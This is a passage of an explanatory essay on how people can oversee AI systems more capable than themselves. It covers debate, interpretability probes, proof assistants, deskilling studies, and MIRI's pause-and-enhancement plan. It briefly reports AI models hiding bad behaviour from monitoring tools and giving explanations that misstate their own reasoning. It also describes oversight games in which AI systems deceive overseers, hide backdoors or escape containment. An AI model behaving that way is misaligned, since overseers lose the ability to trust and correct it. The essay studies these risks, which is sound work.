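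Participants' confidence helped identify the better judgements. Those who were at least 85% confident after a debate were right 75% of the time, but they made up only 28% of the total. When Carro and colleagues combined individual answers into group votes and gave confident participants more weight, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Letting participants discuss the debate with one another did not improve accuracy further.

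Judges were more accurate in earlier studies, where they answered questions about a story that only the debaters could read and quote. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), judges were clearly more accurate with debate than with consultancy when people did the arguing, but not when AI models did.

| Study | Who argued | Correct with one adviser | Correct with debate |
|---|---|---|---|
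| *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* | People | 74% | 84% |
| *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* | AI models | 80% | 78% |
| Carro and colleagues | AI models | 49% | 58% |

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) found that AI debaters helped human judges more than a single AI adviser did. In one version of the experiment, judges were at least 75% confident in their answers to 65% of the questions, and they got 94% of those right.

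The back-and-forth of debate seems to add little. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), an AI judge did about as well as it did with debate when two advisers argued opposite sides without seeing each other's arguments. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal paired strong AI debaters with weaker AI judges on programming problems and logic puzzles. Debate helped in three of the five pairings, and a single critique gave most of the benefit. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them.

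A second informed opinion therefore accounts for most of the gain so far, which is good news for anyone who wants assistance that takes few resources. But these experiments provide little evidence that debaters can help a judge settle a question too big to examine whole, as they do in the invoice example.

Replacing the human judge with an AI model would make debate much faster, but tests of AI judges have had mixed results. In tests by Carro and colleagues, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be due to chance. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), AI judges that imitated people with particular backgrounds and beliefs judged 78.5% of COVID-19 claims correctly, compared with 70.1% for human judges.

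### When people and AI do worse together

An assistant can also make decisions worse if people don't know when to trust it. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each had measured people alone, an AI system alone and the two together. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better.

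One of the experiments used the same set-up for several tasks, with very different results:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

The other experiments followed the same pattern. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both, outperforming people alone by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was better, adding a person made the result worse by 0.54 standard deviations. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to overrule the machine. Combinations did worse at choosing between fixed options than at creative work such as writing. Showing people an explanation or the AI's confidence made no significant difference.

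This is discouraging for oversight, because people most need help judging machines that outperform them. However, the experiments used AI systems from before mid-2023, and only three experiments gave people and AI separate parts of the task in advance.

A Google DeepMind team found that dividing fact-checking between people and an AI system was more accurate than using either alone. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) had both check 1,918 sentences from chatbot answers for factual errors. The AI judged 87.7% of them correctly, and a majority vote of people judged 80.6% correctly. The AI judged each sentence 50 times, and the researchers used the share of matching verdicts as its confidence. On the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower, the AI was right only 60.5% of the time, while people were right 71.3% of the time. Giving those sentences to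 people raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

Giving people search results and quotations raised it further, to 91.3%. When the assistant also showed its verdict and confidence, people relied on it too much. The benefit of showing evidence disappeared as people gained practice, and assistance that pushed them towards an answer eventually did harm.

Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, looked for similar gains in work closer to safety, such as spotting deceptive answers and unsafe plans. They collected judgements from 416 people on 3,957 items. Groups of three people were right on 62.5% of the items, and Anthropic's Sonnet model was right on 65.3%. On 12.7% of all items, people were right and the model was wrong, so someone who always knew which of the two to believe would have scored 65.3 + 12.7 = 78.0%.

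The researchers tried two kinds of assistance. In one, people saw Sonnet's three best answers in random order, with a reason for each. The other was decomposition, in which Google's Gemini split the task into parts, filled in those it was confident about and left the rest to the person. Overall accuracy hardly changed, at 61.7% and 64.5%, but people corrected far fewer of the models' mistakes.

| Assistance | People right when the model was wrong, without help | With help |
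|---|---|---|
| Three possible answers | 36.7% | 20.6% |
| Task split into parts | 36.2% | 21.8% |

People became more accurate on the items that the model had right, which hid the damage in the overall score. But an overseer who agrees with a correct model adds nothing, so it matters more that people corrected fewer of the model's mistakes. Decomposition often left people with little to do. For example, Gemini had already filled in 96% of the parts on questions about different cultures. The comparison was not a randomised experiment, so differences between the groups may account for some of the drop in corrections.

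Shi and colleagues also tested automatic rules for choosing between the human and AI answers. Across 260 combinations of methods and data, even the best rule for each combination scored on average 0.3 percentage points below the human or the AI alone, whichever was better. Jain and colleagues had an easier problem because they studied a single kind of task on which the AI's confidence predicted its mistakes well.

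### Proofs that no person has grasped

Mathematicians have a more dependable kind of help in proof assistants, which are programs that check each step of a proof written in a formal language against fixed rules. In Lean, a popular proof assistant, a small part of the program called the kernel does the final check. People can inspect the kernel or write an independent one, so they don't have to trust the person or AI system that wrote the proof.

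The four colour theorem shows why mathematicians wanted such a tool. It states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions have different colours. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it by reducing the problem to nearly 2,000 cases, which a computer checked in more than 1,000 hours. Nobody could repeat that work by hand, and some mathematicians didn't trust the program. In 2005 Georges Gonthier and Benjamin Werner completed a version of the proof that the proof assistant Coq could check in full. This removed nearly all doubt that the theorem is true, but mathematicians still have no short explanation of why four colours are enough.

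AI systems can now write proofs much faster than people can read them. On 6 October 2026, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, many with Lean proofs. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (October 2026) reports that the manuscripts include a proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture, a famous unsolved problem. OpenAI warned that results without a formal proof could contain errors.

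If a referee needed 40 hours for each manuscript, reading all 722 would take about 14 working years. For a result with a Lean proof, the referee only has to confirm that the formal statement matches the claim in the manuscript. At an hour each, 722 such checks would take about 18 weeks.

Referees need to check that the formal statement matches the intended theorem, because Lean certifies only the exact statement in the file. "Every even prime number greater than 2 is a perfect square" has a valid proof, since no such primes exist. A mistake in a long definition can make a theorem just as empty without anyone noticing. Lean's conventions can also surprise a reader. For example, in the natural numbers, which can't be negative, Lean treats 3 − 5 as 0.

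Mathematicians also read proofs to learn methods they can use elsewhere, and a formal proof thousands of lines long may teach them nothing. Certification at least assures them they won't spend months studying an incorrect proof.

Proof assistants can also check the proofs about programs that Dijkstra wanted, but engineers first have to specify exactly what a program should do, which is easy to get wrong. If the specification for a sorting program requires only that its output be in alphabetical order, a program that always returns an empty list meets it. Nobody can write a complete formal definition of "run this power station safely". Engineers can prove narrower properties, such as that a valve never opens above a certain pressure, but they then have to judge whether those properties are enough.

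### Tools that look inside a model

When people can't state a requirement formally, they can look for warning signs inside the model. The simplest tool for this is a probe. Researchers give a model many questions with known answers and record some of its internal numbers each time. They then fit a formula to predict whether an answer is correct:

score = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *b*

Here the *x* values are the model's internal numbers, and the researchers choose the weights *w* and the constant *b* so that correct answers tend to get high scores. A low score on a new question suggests that the answer may be wrong, even if nobody can check it directly.

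In 2026, Shi and colleagues tested probes on Qwen 3.5 9B, an open-weight model. The probes read the numbers halfway through the network at the end of each answer, and the researchers used their scores to choose between the model's answer and a person's. This helped on some sets of questions, but no method that used the model's internals was consistently better than always relying on whichever was more accurate overall, the model or the person.

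A probe depends on patterns in the questions used to build it, so it may fail on other kinds of questions. It also needs access to the model's internals, which outsiders don't have for most leading systems. And while a probe can warn people that an answer is probably wrong, it can't show them what is wrong with it.

More ambitious tools trace how a model reaches an answer. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) examined how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One part of the calculation estimated the total while another found the last digit. When the researchers asked the model how it had reached 95, its answer described carrying the one. Tracing can therefore reveal that a model's explanation doesn't match what it did. However, the method gave a satisfying account of only about a quarter of the prompts the researchers tried.

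Training a model until such tools stop giving warnings carries the same risk as training its written reasoning. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) caution in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* that the model could learn to hide its bad behaviour instead of stopping it.

### Who checks the assistant?

An assistant that can judge a very capable system may be too capable for people to judge. Checking it with another assistant raises the same problem. In mathematics, this regress ends with a proof-checking kernel that people can inspect. With an AI critic, it ends only when the critic makes claims that a person can confirm, such as that a particular line of code contains an error.

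Some researchers propose a chain of oversight. People would start with a weak model they trust and use it to oversee a slightly stronger one. Once they trusted that model too, they would use it to oversee the next. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated how often this would work. They had AI models play games in which an overseer tries to stop an opponent from deceiving it or escaping, and rated each model's skill on the Elo scale used in chess. If the opponent's rating in a game is *d* points higher than the overseer's, the overseer wins with probability

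1 / (1 + 10^(*d*/400))

An overseer rated 400 points below its opponent wins one game in 11. But some games favour the overseer, so it may do well even against an opponent with more general ability. Suppose the overseer is rated 400 points above an opponent of equal general ability, and each extra point of general ability adds one point to either side's rating. The chain of oversight has to reach a system 800 points above the first overseer, and every step has to succeed.

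| Steps in the chain | Chance of success at each step | Chance that all succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 9% |
| 2 | 50% | 25% |
| 4 | 76% | 33% |
| 8 | 85% | 27% |

Smaller steps are safer, but they make the chain longer, which gives it more places to fail. In this example, a chain of four steps works best, but it still fails two times out of three.

The researchers then used their measurements to estimate success for a system 400 points above the overseer in general ability, assuming the best number of steps for each game.

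| Game | What the overseer has to do | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the side with the correct answer | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the secret enemy in a group of players | 13.5% |
| Backdoor code | Spot a harmful function hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargame | Stop an AI system from escaping in a role-play | 9.4% |

The figure for debate looks much better than the others, but guessing would succeed half the time. Success generally fell as the gap widened.

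These estimates don't show how well people would oversee machines, because AI models played every role. The researchers also told the opponents to misbehave, and the hidden functions were often obvious to people. Even a much better success rate might not be enough if people had to repeat the process for each new generation of machines. With a 10% risk of permanently losing control each time, people would have less than a 50% chance of still being in control after seven generations.

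Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind expect that people will need AI's help to supervise sufficiently powerful systems, especially at the speed and scale of machines. They also consider it plausible that AI will speed up research so much that people have little time to react to new problems. AI might then take on more of the safety work, though they don't claim that it must do most of it.

MIRI objects that people could not safely hand over to AI the central problem of making a superintelligence do what people want. *Why would making humans smarter help?*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that an AI system would have to be smart enough to be dangerous before it could solve a problem that defeats the best human researchers. The supplement adds that developers have no correct solutions to train the system on and no way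 to tell whether its proposal is safe. It compares today's researchers to alchemists, who sincerely believed they were close to turning lead into gold and lacked the knowledge to see that they were wrong.

The two sides are partly discussing different machines. Shah and colleagues plan for systems about as capable as the top 1% of skilled adults and leave the new risks of superintelligence for later work. They also assume AI will improve without large, sudden jumps, so that developers can test each method on one generation of systems before relying on it for the next. MIRI thinks methods that work on weaker systems could fail on a superintelligence, and that nobody would then get a second attempt.

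MIRI's objection is weaker for safety work that people can test. If an AI system reports a flaw in a company's monitoring software, engineers can try to exploit it. They can't test a proof that a superintelligence will always respect human wishes this way, because someone would first have to define those wishes precisely, and a failed test might leave nobody able to correct the mistake.

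## What people learn from machines and what skills they lose

Checking an AI system's work takes skill, even when engineers can test the results. People who work with a stronger machine may learn some of that skill from it, or they may lose the skill they already had. The clearest way to find out is to take the machine away and measure how well they do.

### Chess ideas from AlphaZero

Google DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself and became much stronger than any person. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues searched its neural network for ideas that human players lacked, then tried to teach these ideas to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions (*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, 2025).

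Before it moves, AlphaZero explores many possible continuations, and its network turns each position into thousands of numbers. The researchers scored positions with a weighted sum of these numbers, much like the probes in the previous section. For each concept, they looked for weights, most of them zero, that scored AlphaZero's chosen continuation higher than the rejected ones at every step. In a simplified example with only two numbers per position, the chosen continuation might run through (3, 1) and (4, 2), and a rejected one through (1, 1) and (2, 5). Weights of 1 and 0 are enough here, because they give the chosen continuation scores of 3 and 4 and the rejected one scores of 1 and 2. The first number then stands for something that the chosen plan increases, such as the activity of a player's pieces.

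This method produced many candidates, so the researchers applied two filters:

1. A concept had to be teachable. The researchers collected positions that illustrated it and found an early version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final version's move in fewer than a fifth of them. They trained this "student" on some of the positions and tested it on the rest. This filter removed 97.6% of the candidates.
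2. A concept had to be new. The researchers kept it only if they could rebuild its weights more accurately from patterns in AlphaZero's games than from patterns in human games. This removed 27.1% of the remainder.

About 17 of every 1,000 candidates would pass both filters. Many candidates were familiar ideas or fitted only a single position, so this doesn't mean people could never learn the rest of what AlphaZero uses.

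Each grandmaster first solved a set of puzzles alone, then studied AlphaZero's continuations for those puzzles, and finally solved new puzzles based on the same concepts, which nobody described in words.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 25% to 47%. In one puzzle, a grandmaster developed a bishop straight to a natural square. AlphaZero took two moves to reach the same square. It first attacked from another square so that Black would push a pawn to drive the bishop away. The pawn move weakened Black's king so much that White could later give up the queen for a bishop and a knight.

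The study tested only four grandmasters and had no comparison group. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the players may simply have learned to look for stranger moves. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move, so the scores show that the players became better at predicting the program's moves. The researchers also found it hard to say what the puzzles for one concept had in common.

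### Go players after AlphaGo

The board game Go offers much more data. In 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, and programs of similar strength became freely available the next year. *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) examined more than 5.8 million moves by professionals between 1950 and 2021. It used a superhuman program to compare the chance of winning after each human move with the chance after the program's own choice. The professionals made significantly better moves once such programs existed. They also played more previously unrecorded moves, and these new moves became more likely to be good.

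Professionals play tournament games without a machine, so the improvement reflects what they had learned. *Computers and chess masters* (Bilalić, Graf and Vaci, 2024) describes another study of Go, in which move quality rose by about two percentage points within two years and then levelled off. Younger players gained the most. The paper also describes a natural experiment that helps to rule out other causes. Players in the South Korean army, who had no access to the new programs, did not improve significantly, while their peers with access did.

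Some of the gain may come from copying. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* notes that human moves have matched a program's choices much more often since 2017. According to Scientific American, Shin and colleagues checked whether players had memorised sequences and found that memorisation could not fully explain the improvement. How much players memorise matters for oversight, because a memorised opening does not help them judge an unfamiliar position.

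Elite chess players have not had the same boost. Bilalić and colleagues analysed 11.6 million of their decisions and found mostly steady improvement over four decades, with no significant effect so far from engines based on neural networks. These players had trained with very strong conventional engines since the late 1990s, so they may have had less left to learn.

Even in Go, people remain far behind machines. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* reports that no human has reached an Elo rating above 3,900, while AlphaGo Zero, a later version of AlphaGo, reached 5,185. By the Elo formula, a player rated 3,900 would win about one game in 1,600 against it.

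### Doctors after working with AI

Endoscopists look for growths in the bowel with a camera, and AI software can mark suspicious spots on their screen. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 1,443 examinations that 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres performed without AI, and measured how often they found an adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. The rate fell from 28.4% in the three months before the centres introduced the software to 22.4% in the three months after. The 95% confidence interval for the fall was 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. Marcin Romańczyk, one of the researchers, told Fortune (2025) that the result surprised him and suggested that doctors had come to rely too much on AI.

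The doctors may have missed more for other reasons. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, warns against blaming AI alone. The centres carried out 795 examinations in the first period and 1,382 in the second, so the doctors may have been more tired or hurried. Sánchez's review of AI in diagnosis, *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), treats before-and-after comparisons like this one as a reason for further research, not as proof.

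If AI did cause the fall, lack of practice is unlikely to be the main reason, because the doctors still did almost half of their examinations without AI. A change in how they looked at the screen seems more likely. In an earlier experiment, people's eyes travelled a shorter distance when the software marked growths for them.

A larger trial in Norway found no lasting loss of skill. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with AI, and counted the examinations in which the doctor found at least one growth of 5 mm or more.

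| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, neither group was significantly better or worse after AI than before it. Individually, six doctors got worse, five improved and two stayed about the same.

The Polish study measured doctors' unaided work while they were still using AI for other patients, whereas the Norwegian study measured it after they had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may fade once doctors stop using the software. The experienced Norwegian doctors also found no more growths with AI than without it, so they may never have relied on it much. The Norwegian trial was also too small to rule out real harm. For the experienced doctors, its confidence interval includes a fall from 28.3%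 to about 23%, nearly as large as the fall in the Polish study.

Trainees might even benefit from using AI. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that doctors who trained with AI did better in the examinations they later performed themselves, but the study was retrospective and included only six endoscopists.

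### Students who practise with a chatbot

Students can fail to learn a skill in the first place. Bastani and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised experiment with nearly 1,000 high-school students in Turkey, who practised mathematics problems and then took an exam without help. One group practised with an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4 and another with a "tutor" version that gave hints but not solutions. The table compares both groups with students who practised without AI.

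| Practised with | Practice problems | Exam without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | 48% better | 17% worse |
| Tutor version | 127% better | No significant difference |

The economist Gao (2025), in *Artificial or Human Intelligence?*, concludes that students with the ordinary chatbot were copying its answers. The chatbot got about half the problems wrong, and its errors lowered students' practice scores but had no effect on their exam results. If students had tried to understand the wrong solutions, they would probably have repeated some of the mistakes in the exam. Gao also points out that the researchers gave the tutor version the correct solutions, which may explain part of its advantage in practice. Since the exam came straight after the practice, the experiment doesn't show how long the harm lasts.

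Gao describes similar results from a laboratory course in Python programming. Students with a chatbot covered more topics but understood each one less well, and were more likely to overestimate their ability. When they could copy and paste the chatbot's answers, they made 42% of their requests for a solution before making any attempt themselves.

In a study of chess players that Gao summarises, engine feedback helped people who asked for it after a loss and harmed those who asked after a win. Stronger players asked after losses more often, so the feedback widened the gap between them and weaker players.

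### The ironies of automation

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) why operators of automated factories and power stations lose skills they still need. Designers automate the tasks they know how to, usually the routine ones. Operators keep the tasks designers can't automate but lose the routine work that gave them practice for those tasks.

Suppose operators correct a chemical plant 1,000 times a year, and ten of those corrections are difficult. If a controller takes over the 990 easy ones, the operators get one hundredth of the practice, and every correction they make is difficult. They also lack the recent feel for the plant that comes from running it by hand.

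In between, they have to watch for faults that rarely occur. Bainbridge cited research showing that even a motivated person can't pay close attention to a display for more than about half an hour if almost nothing happens on it. Better automation makes this harder because faults become rarer. She concluded that the most reliable systems may need the greatest investment in training.

Lisanne Bainbridge suggested letting operators run the plant by hand briefly each shift, or practise on a simulator. A simulator keeps general skills fresh, but its designers can't include faults that nobody has foreseen.

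### Overseeing AI agents

AI agents often stop to ask a person for permission. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) applies Bainbridge's argument to the people who approve these requests, and argues that "oversight degrades the overseer". An overseer has to keep track of the agent's plan, its tools and its earlier actions, while long records of its work arrive faster than anyone can read them. After many harmless requests, people approve the next one without looking closely. They also do less of the underlying work themselves, so they become worse at recognising mistakes.

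Mitchell and colleagues also describe how poor oversight could make the agents worse. Developers often use people's approvals as a sign of success when they train the next version. A tired reviewer approves a confident summary more readily than a detailed plan that raises awkward questions. Training would then favour confident summaries, which give the next reviewer less to examine.

The argument is plausible, but the paper reports no experiment on people who oversee agents. It relies on studies of other kinds of automation, on programmers' accounts of their own work, and on early evidence that people who write essays with a chatbot show weaker connections between brain regions while they write. Many of these studies show that people trust a machine too much while using it, which does not show that they have lost an ability.

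One objection is that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns pages for a person to judge, while an agent takes actions that a person has to authorise as they happen. They also doubt that people can adapt as fast as agents improve.

Their proposed remedies include these:

- Reviewers record their own decision before they see the agent's recommendation.
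- They regularly do the underlying work without AI.
- They take breaks and rotate between tasks.
- Employers don't let people approve work if they benefit from its approval.
- Employers plant known errors in the agent's output and see whether reviewers catch them.

Planted errors are especially useful because they let an employer measure how closely reviewers pay attention. Suppose reviewers catch 12 of 20 planted errors, or 60%, and find 30 real ones. If real errors are as easy to spot as planted ones, there were about 30/0.6 = 50 real errors, and the reviewers missed about 20. If the catch rate fell, the employer would see the problem before a serious mistake got through. But employers could use the results to punish people, and reviewers might learn to look only for the kinds of error that employers usually plant.

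### Why students may choose to learn less

Gao's own contribution is a mathematical model of how AI changes the reward for learning. Problems run from the easiest, at 0, to the hardest, at 1. A student with ability *a* can solve every problem up to *a*. The AI system solves problems up to difficulty *d* with probability *p* and none beyond that. When *a* is less than *d*, the student and the AI together solve a share of

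*a* + *p*(*d* − *a*)

Without AI, learning one more percent of the problems lets the student solve one more percent. With AI, the gain below *d* is only 1 − *p* percent, because the AI would have solved the rest anyway. Above *d*, the student gets the full benefit again, but must first learn everything the AI can already do.

Gao doesn't choose a particular cost of learning. For illustration, suppose that reaching ability *a* costs *a*²/(2*t*), where *t* is the level the student would choose without AI. Students pick the level that gives them the most solved problems after subtracting the cost. With an AI system that solves half of the easiest 60% of problems, three students would choose as follows:

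| Ability without AI | Ability with AI | Solved by student and AI together |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 15% | 37.5% |
| 70% | 35% | 47.5% |
| 90% | 90% | 90% |

The weakest student solves more problems with AI. The middle student solves far fewer but prefers this outcome, because the saved effort is worth more to them than the problems they no longer solve. The strongest student keeps learning. In this example, a student just below the dividing line of 80% learns about 40% of the material and a student just above it learns about 80%, so a small difference in how much effort learning takes becomes a large difference in ability.

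A more accurate AI can make the loss worse. If the AI solved all of the easiest 60% of the problems, none of the three students would learn anything. Each would solve exactly 60%, and nobody would be left who could solve the harder problems.

The result holds only if AI doesn't make learning much easier. If AI reduced the effort of learning by more than 12.5% at every level, the middle student would go back to learning and reach more than 80%. A good tutor might reduce the effort that much. The model also puts all knowledge on a single scale, and Gao has not yet tested it against data.

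Teachers can change the incentive by giving some marks for work done without AI. Gao calculates what share of marks this should be when students overestimate the AI's accuracy. If the AI is right 50% of the time and students believe it is right 80% of the time, AI should be allowed for 50/80 = 62.5% of the marks and banned for the other 37.5%. If students judged its accuracy correctly, AI would be allowed for all the marks under this model. However, an AI mistake counts in the model only as one more unsolved problem. A mistake in a hospital or a power station can do much more harm, which strengthens the case for keeping people who can catch it.

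### Withholding help to protect skills

The tutor version in the Turkish experiment used the same underlying model as the ordinary chatbot, but its designers added a small capability limit that stopped it from doing the whole task. This kind of limit protects people's ability to learn, while a compute cap reduces how much they have to keep up with.

Withholding all help can be a mistake, as the Korean army players found when their peers improved and they didn't. Go players usually study with a program after playing a game themselves, while many of the Python students asked for the answer before trying. This suggests that designers should make a system wait until the person has tried, and then explain what went wrong.

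How much is lost by practising without AI depends on the work. Suppose AI doubles what a programmer can produce. One day a week without it would reduce their weekly output from ten units to nine, which many companies could accept. If trainee endoscopists worked without AI, the harm would fall on patients. In the Norwegian trial, inexperienced doctors found larger growths in about eight more patients out of every 100 when they used AI. A hospital could avoid that harm by having trainees practise on recorded examinations.

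Voluntary limits are easy to get around, since a student who dislikes the tutor version of a chatbot can open another one on a phone. An employer that asks its staff to practise unaided may also lose business to one that doesn't. Regular tests without AI would be harder to evade. People could use whatever help they liked between tests but would still have to keep their skills. Airline pilots already have to show in regular simulator checks that they can fly without the autopilot.

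## Pausing machines until people are enhanced

Regular tests can stop people's skills from fading, but they can't give anyone abilities that no person has ever had. Some researchers think people will need such abilities before they can safely build a superintelligence. They want governments to halt the most advanced AI development and use the time to raise human intelligence.

### MIRI's argument

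MIRI, which wants to ban training above 10²⁴ FLOP, is the best-known supporter of this plan. In its *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, the institute hoped that countries would prevent powerful AGI for long enough to develop human enhancement, brain emulation or some other way out of danger. Its argument runs as follows:

1. Nobody knows how to solve the alignment problem, which is to make an AI system pursue what people intend. MIRI's leaders expect a superintelligence built with anything like current methods to kill everyone.
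2. Researchers can't solve the problem by trial and error, because they might not survive the first serious error.
3. They can't leave it to AI either, because a system clever enough to solve it would already be dangerous and nobody could check its answer.
4. Governments therefore have to stop anyone from building a superintelligence. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) compares four ways the world could respond to advanced AI. Only a global "off switch", which governments would probably then use, avoids an unacceptable risk of catastrophe.
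5. No government can monitor AI development forever, so people need what the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* calls an "off-ramp".
6. The most promising off-ramp is to make some people intelligent enough to solve the alignment problem, and to give them years or decades to work on it.

Yudkowsky and Soares are much surer of the halt than of human enhancement. In the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, they say it is very uncertain whether enhancement would work, and they invite people who dislike the idea to support the halt anyway.

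Yudkowsky and Soares think enhancement can't make the halt unnecessary, though the plan would be easier to carry out if it could. In another part of the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, they compare enhanced people to cyborg horses built with the technology of 1908, the year Ford introduced the Model T. Engineers might eventually build a horse that keeps up with a racing car. But they would build the racing car first, even with a 20-year head start on the horse, because they can change any part of a car but have to design a cyborg horse around an existing animal.

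The difference in pace is real, though an analogy can't prove the claim. The AI Security Institute estimates that the length of cyber task AI systems can manage doubles every 4.2 months. At that rate, it would double 57 times before a child born today turned 20. The trend is very unlikely to last that long, but even a tenth as many doublings would make the tasks about 50 times longer.

Solving the alignment problem is different from keeping pace with machines, because the problem would not get harder during a halt while people worked on it. Researchers would settle a superintelligence's aims before anyone switched it on, so they would not have to outwit it. Yudkowsky and Soares point to Albert Einstein, who worked out general relativity from very little evidence, long before anyone could check it against satellite clocks. They want researchers one or two steps beyond Einstein or the mathematician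 John von Neumann. They want these researchers to notice when they are fooling themselves, and to be right when they expect a design to work.

Enhanced researchers could be valuable even if they were no better at inventing designs for a safe superintelligence, as long as they were much better at rejecting bad ones. Suppose one in every 100 proposed designs would work. If reviewers accept every good design but also 5% of the bad ones, they will accept about six of every 100, of which only one works. If they accepted just 0.1% of the bad ones, more than nine in ten of the accepted designs would work.

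There is little evidence that intelligence brings this kind of self-criticism. Stanovich, West and Toplak (2013) reviewed research on "myside bias", the habit of judging evidence by whether it supports one's own opinion, and found that the bias was only very weakly related to intelligence. People far beyond the normal range of intelligence might be different, but nobody has been able to study them.

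Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that people come "pre-aligned", because even the cleverest have roughly the same emotions and social motives as everyone else, while an AI system's motives may be completely alien. They accept that a group of enhanced people might seize power, and they suggest reducing the risk by starting with people who are visibly altruistic, enhancing them slowly and putting them in a well-designed institution. This advice suits methods that work on adults, but genetic selection would enhance people before anyone could tell whether they were altruistic.

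### How long the pause would have to last

The table gives a rough minimum pause for each kind of enhancement, assuming that genetically selected children start research at 24. The figure for stronger genetic selection comes from a commenter on *HIA and X-risk part 2* (2026), an essay by Benson-Tilsen on human intelligence amplification (HIA), who thinks $200 million to $1 billion could make the method technically possible within five to ten years.

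| Method | Possible gain | Shortest pause before enhanced people could start work |
|---|---|---|
| Stimulants | 2–3 IQ points on some tests | None |
| One more year of school | 1–5 points | 1 year |
| Choosing among ten embryos | 4–7 points | 25 years |
| Stronger genetic selection | Perhaps 50 points | 30–35 years |
| Editing adults' genes | At most 30–45 points, by an optimistic guess | Unknown |
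| Implants with a million connections | Unknown | 20–70 years |
| Brain emulation | Unknown | Unknown, probably decades |

Methods quick enough for a short pause have effects far too small for MIRI's purpose. Stronger genetic selection might be powerful enough, but the children would need time to grow up and do the research. If laboratories took seven years to develop the method, the first children were born a year later, and they spent ten years on alignment after turning 24, the pause would last 42 years. Another commenter guesses that enhancement would take about 50 years to add even 20 or 30 points, because doctors would want to see one lightly modified generation grow up healthy before attempting larger changes.

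No AI company has paused for nearly that long. The pauses of 2026 ranged from 11 days to a planned six weeks or more, and Amodei would like an extra year or two. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the United States and China both stopped but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the two countries would probably have a couple of years before the next competitor caught up. The treaty that Scher and colleagues propose is meant to last for decades if necessary, but they concede that the political will for it does not yet exist.

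Better algorithms would also weaken the treaty's limits over 42 years. The treaty bans training that uses at least 100 times the computation that triggers inspection. If algorithms improved by 12% a year, training too small to be inspected could match the training banned today within those 42 years. Even the lowest current estimate is that algorithms improve threefold each year, so governments would have to keep lowering the thresholds.

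Cheaper chips would cause a similar problem. If computation per dollar kept growing by a factor of 1.3 a year, a cluster that costs $500,000 today would cost about $8 at the end of the pause. It is hard to believe that any real technology would improve that much, but the calculation shows why governments would have to restrain chip-making as well as AI research. Otherwise, a developer could make an enormous jump in capability on the day the pause ended.

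The history of nuclear weapons is only somewhat encouraging. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has been in force since 1970, so countries can keep up a restriction for more than half a century. But in that time South Africa, India, Pakistan and North Korea all built nuclear weapons. MIRI's argument implies that a pause would fail if even one country built a superintelligence.

A long pause also means more deaths if AI would have cured diseases. At the current rate, some 2.6 billion people would die in 42 years. Bostrom usually finds that the best delay is under ten years, so by his reasoning MIRI's plan makes sense only if an earlier launch would almost certainly be fatal, or if narrow medical tools could provide most of the cures in the meantime.

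### Could ordinary researchers use the time instead?

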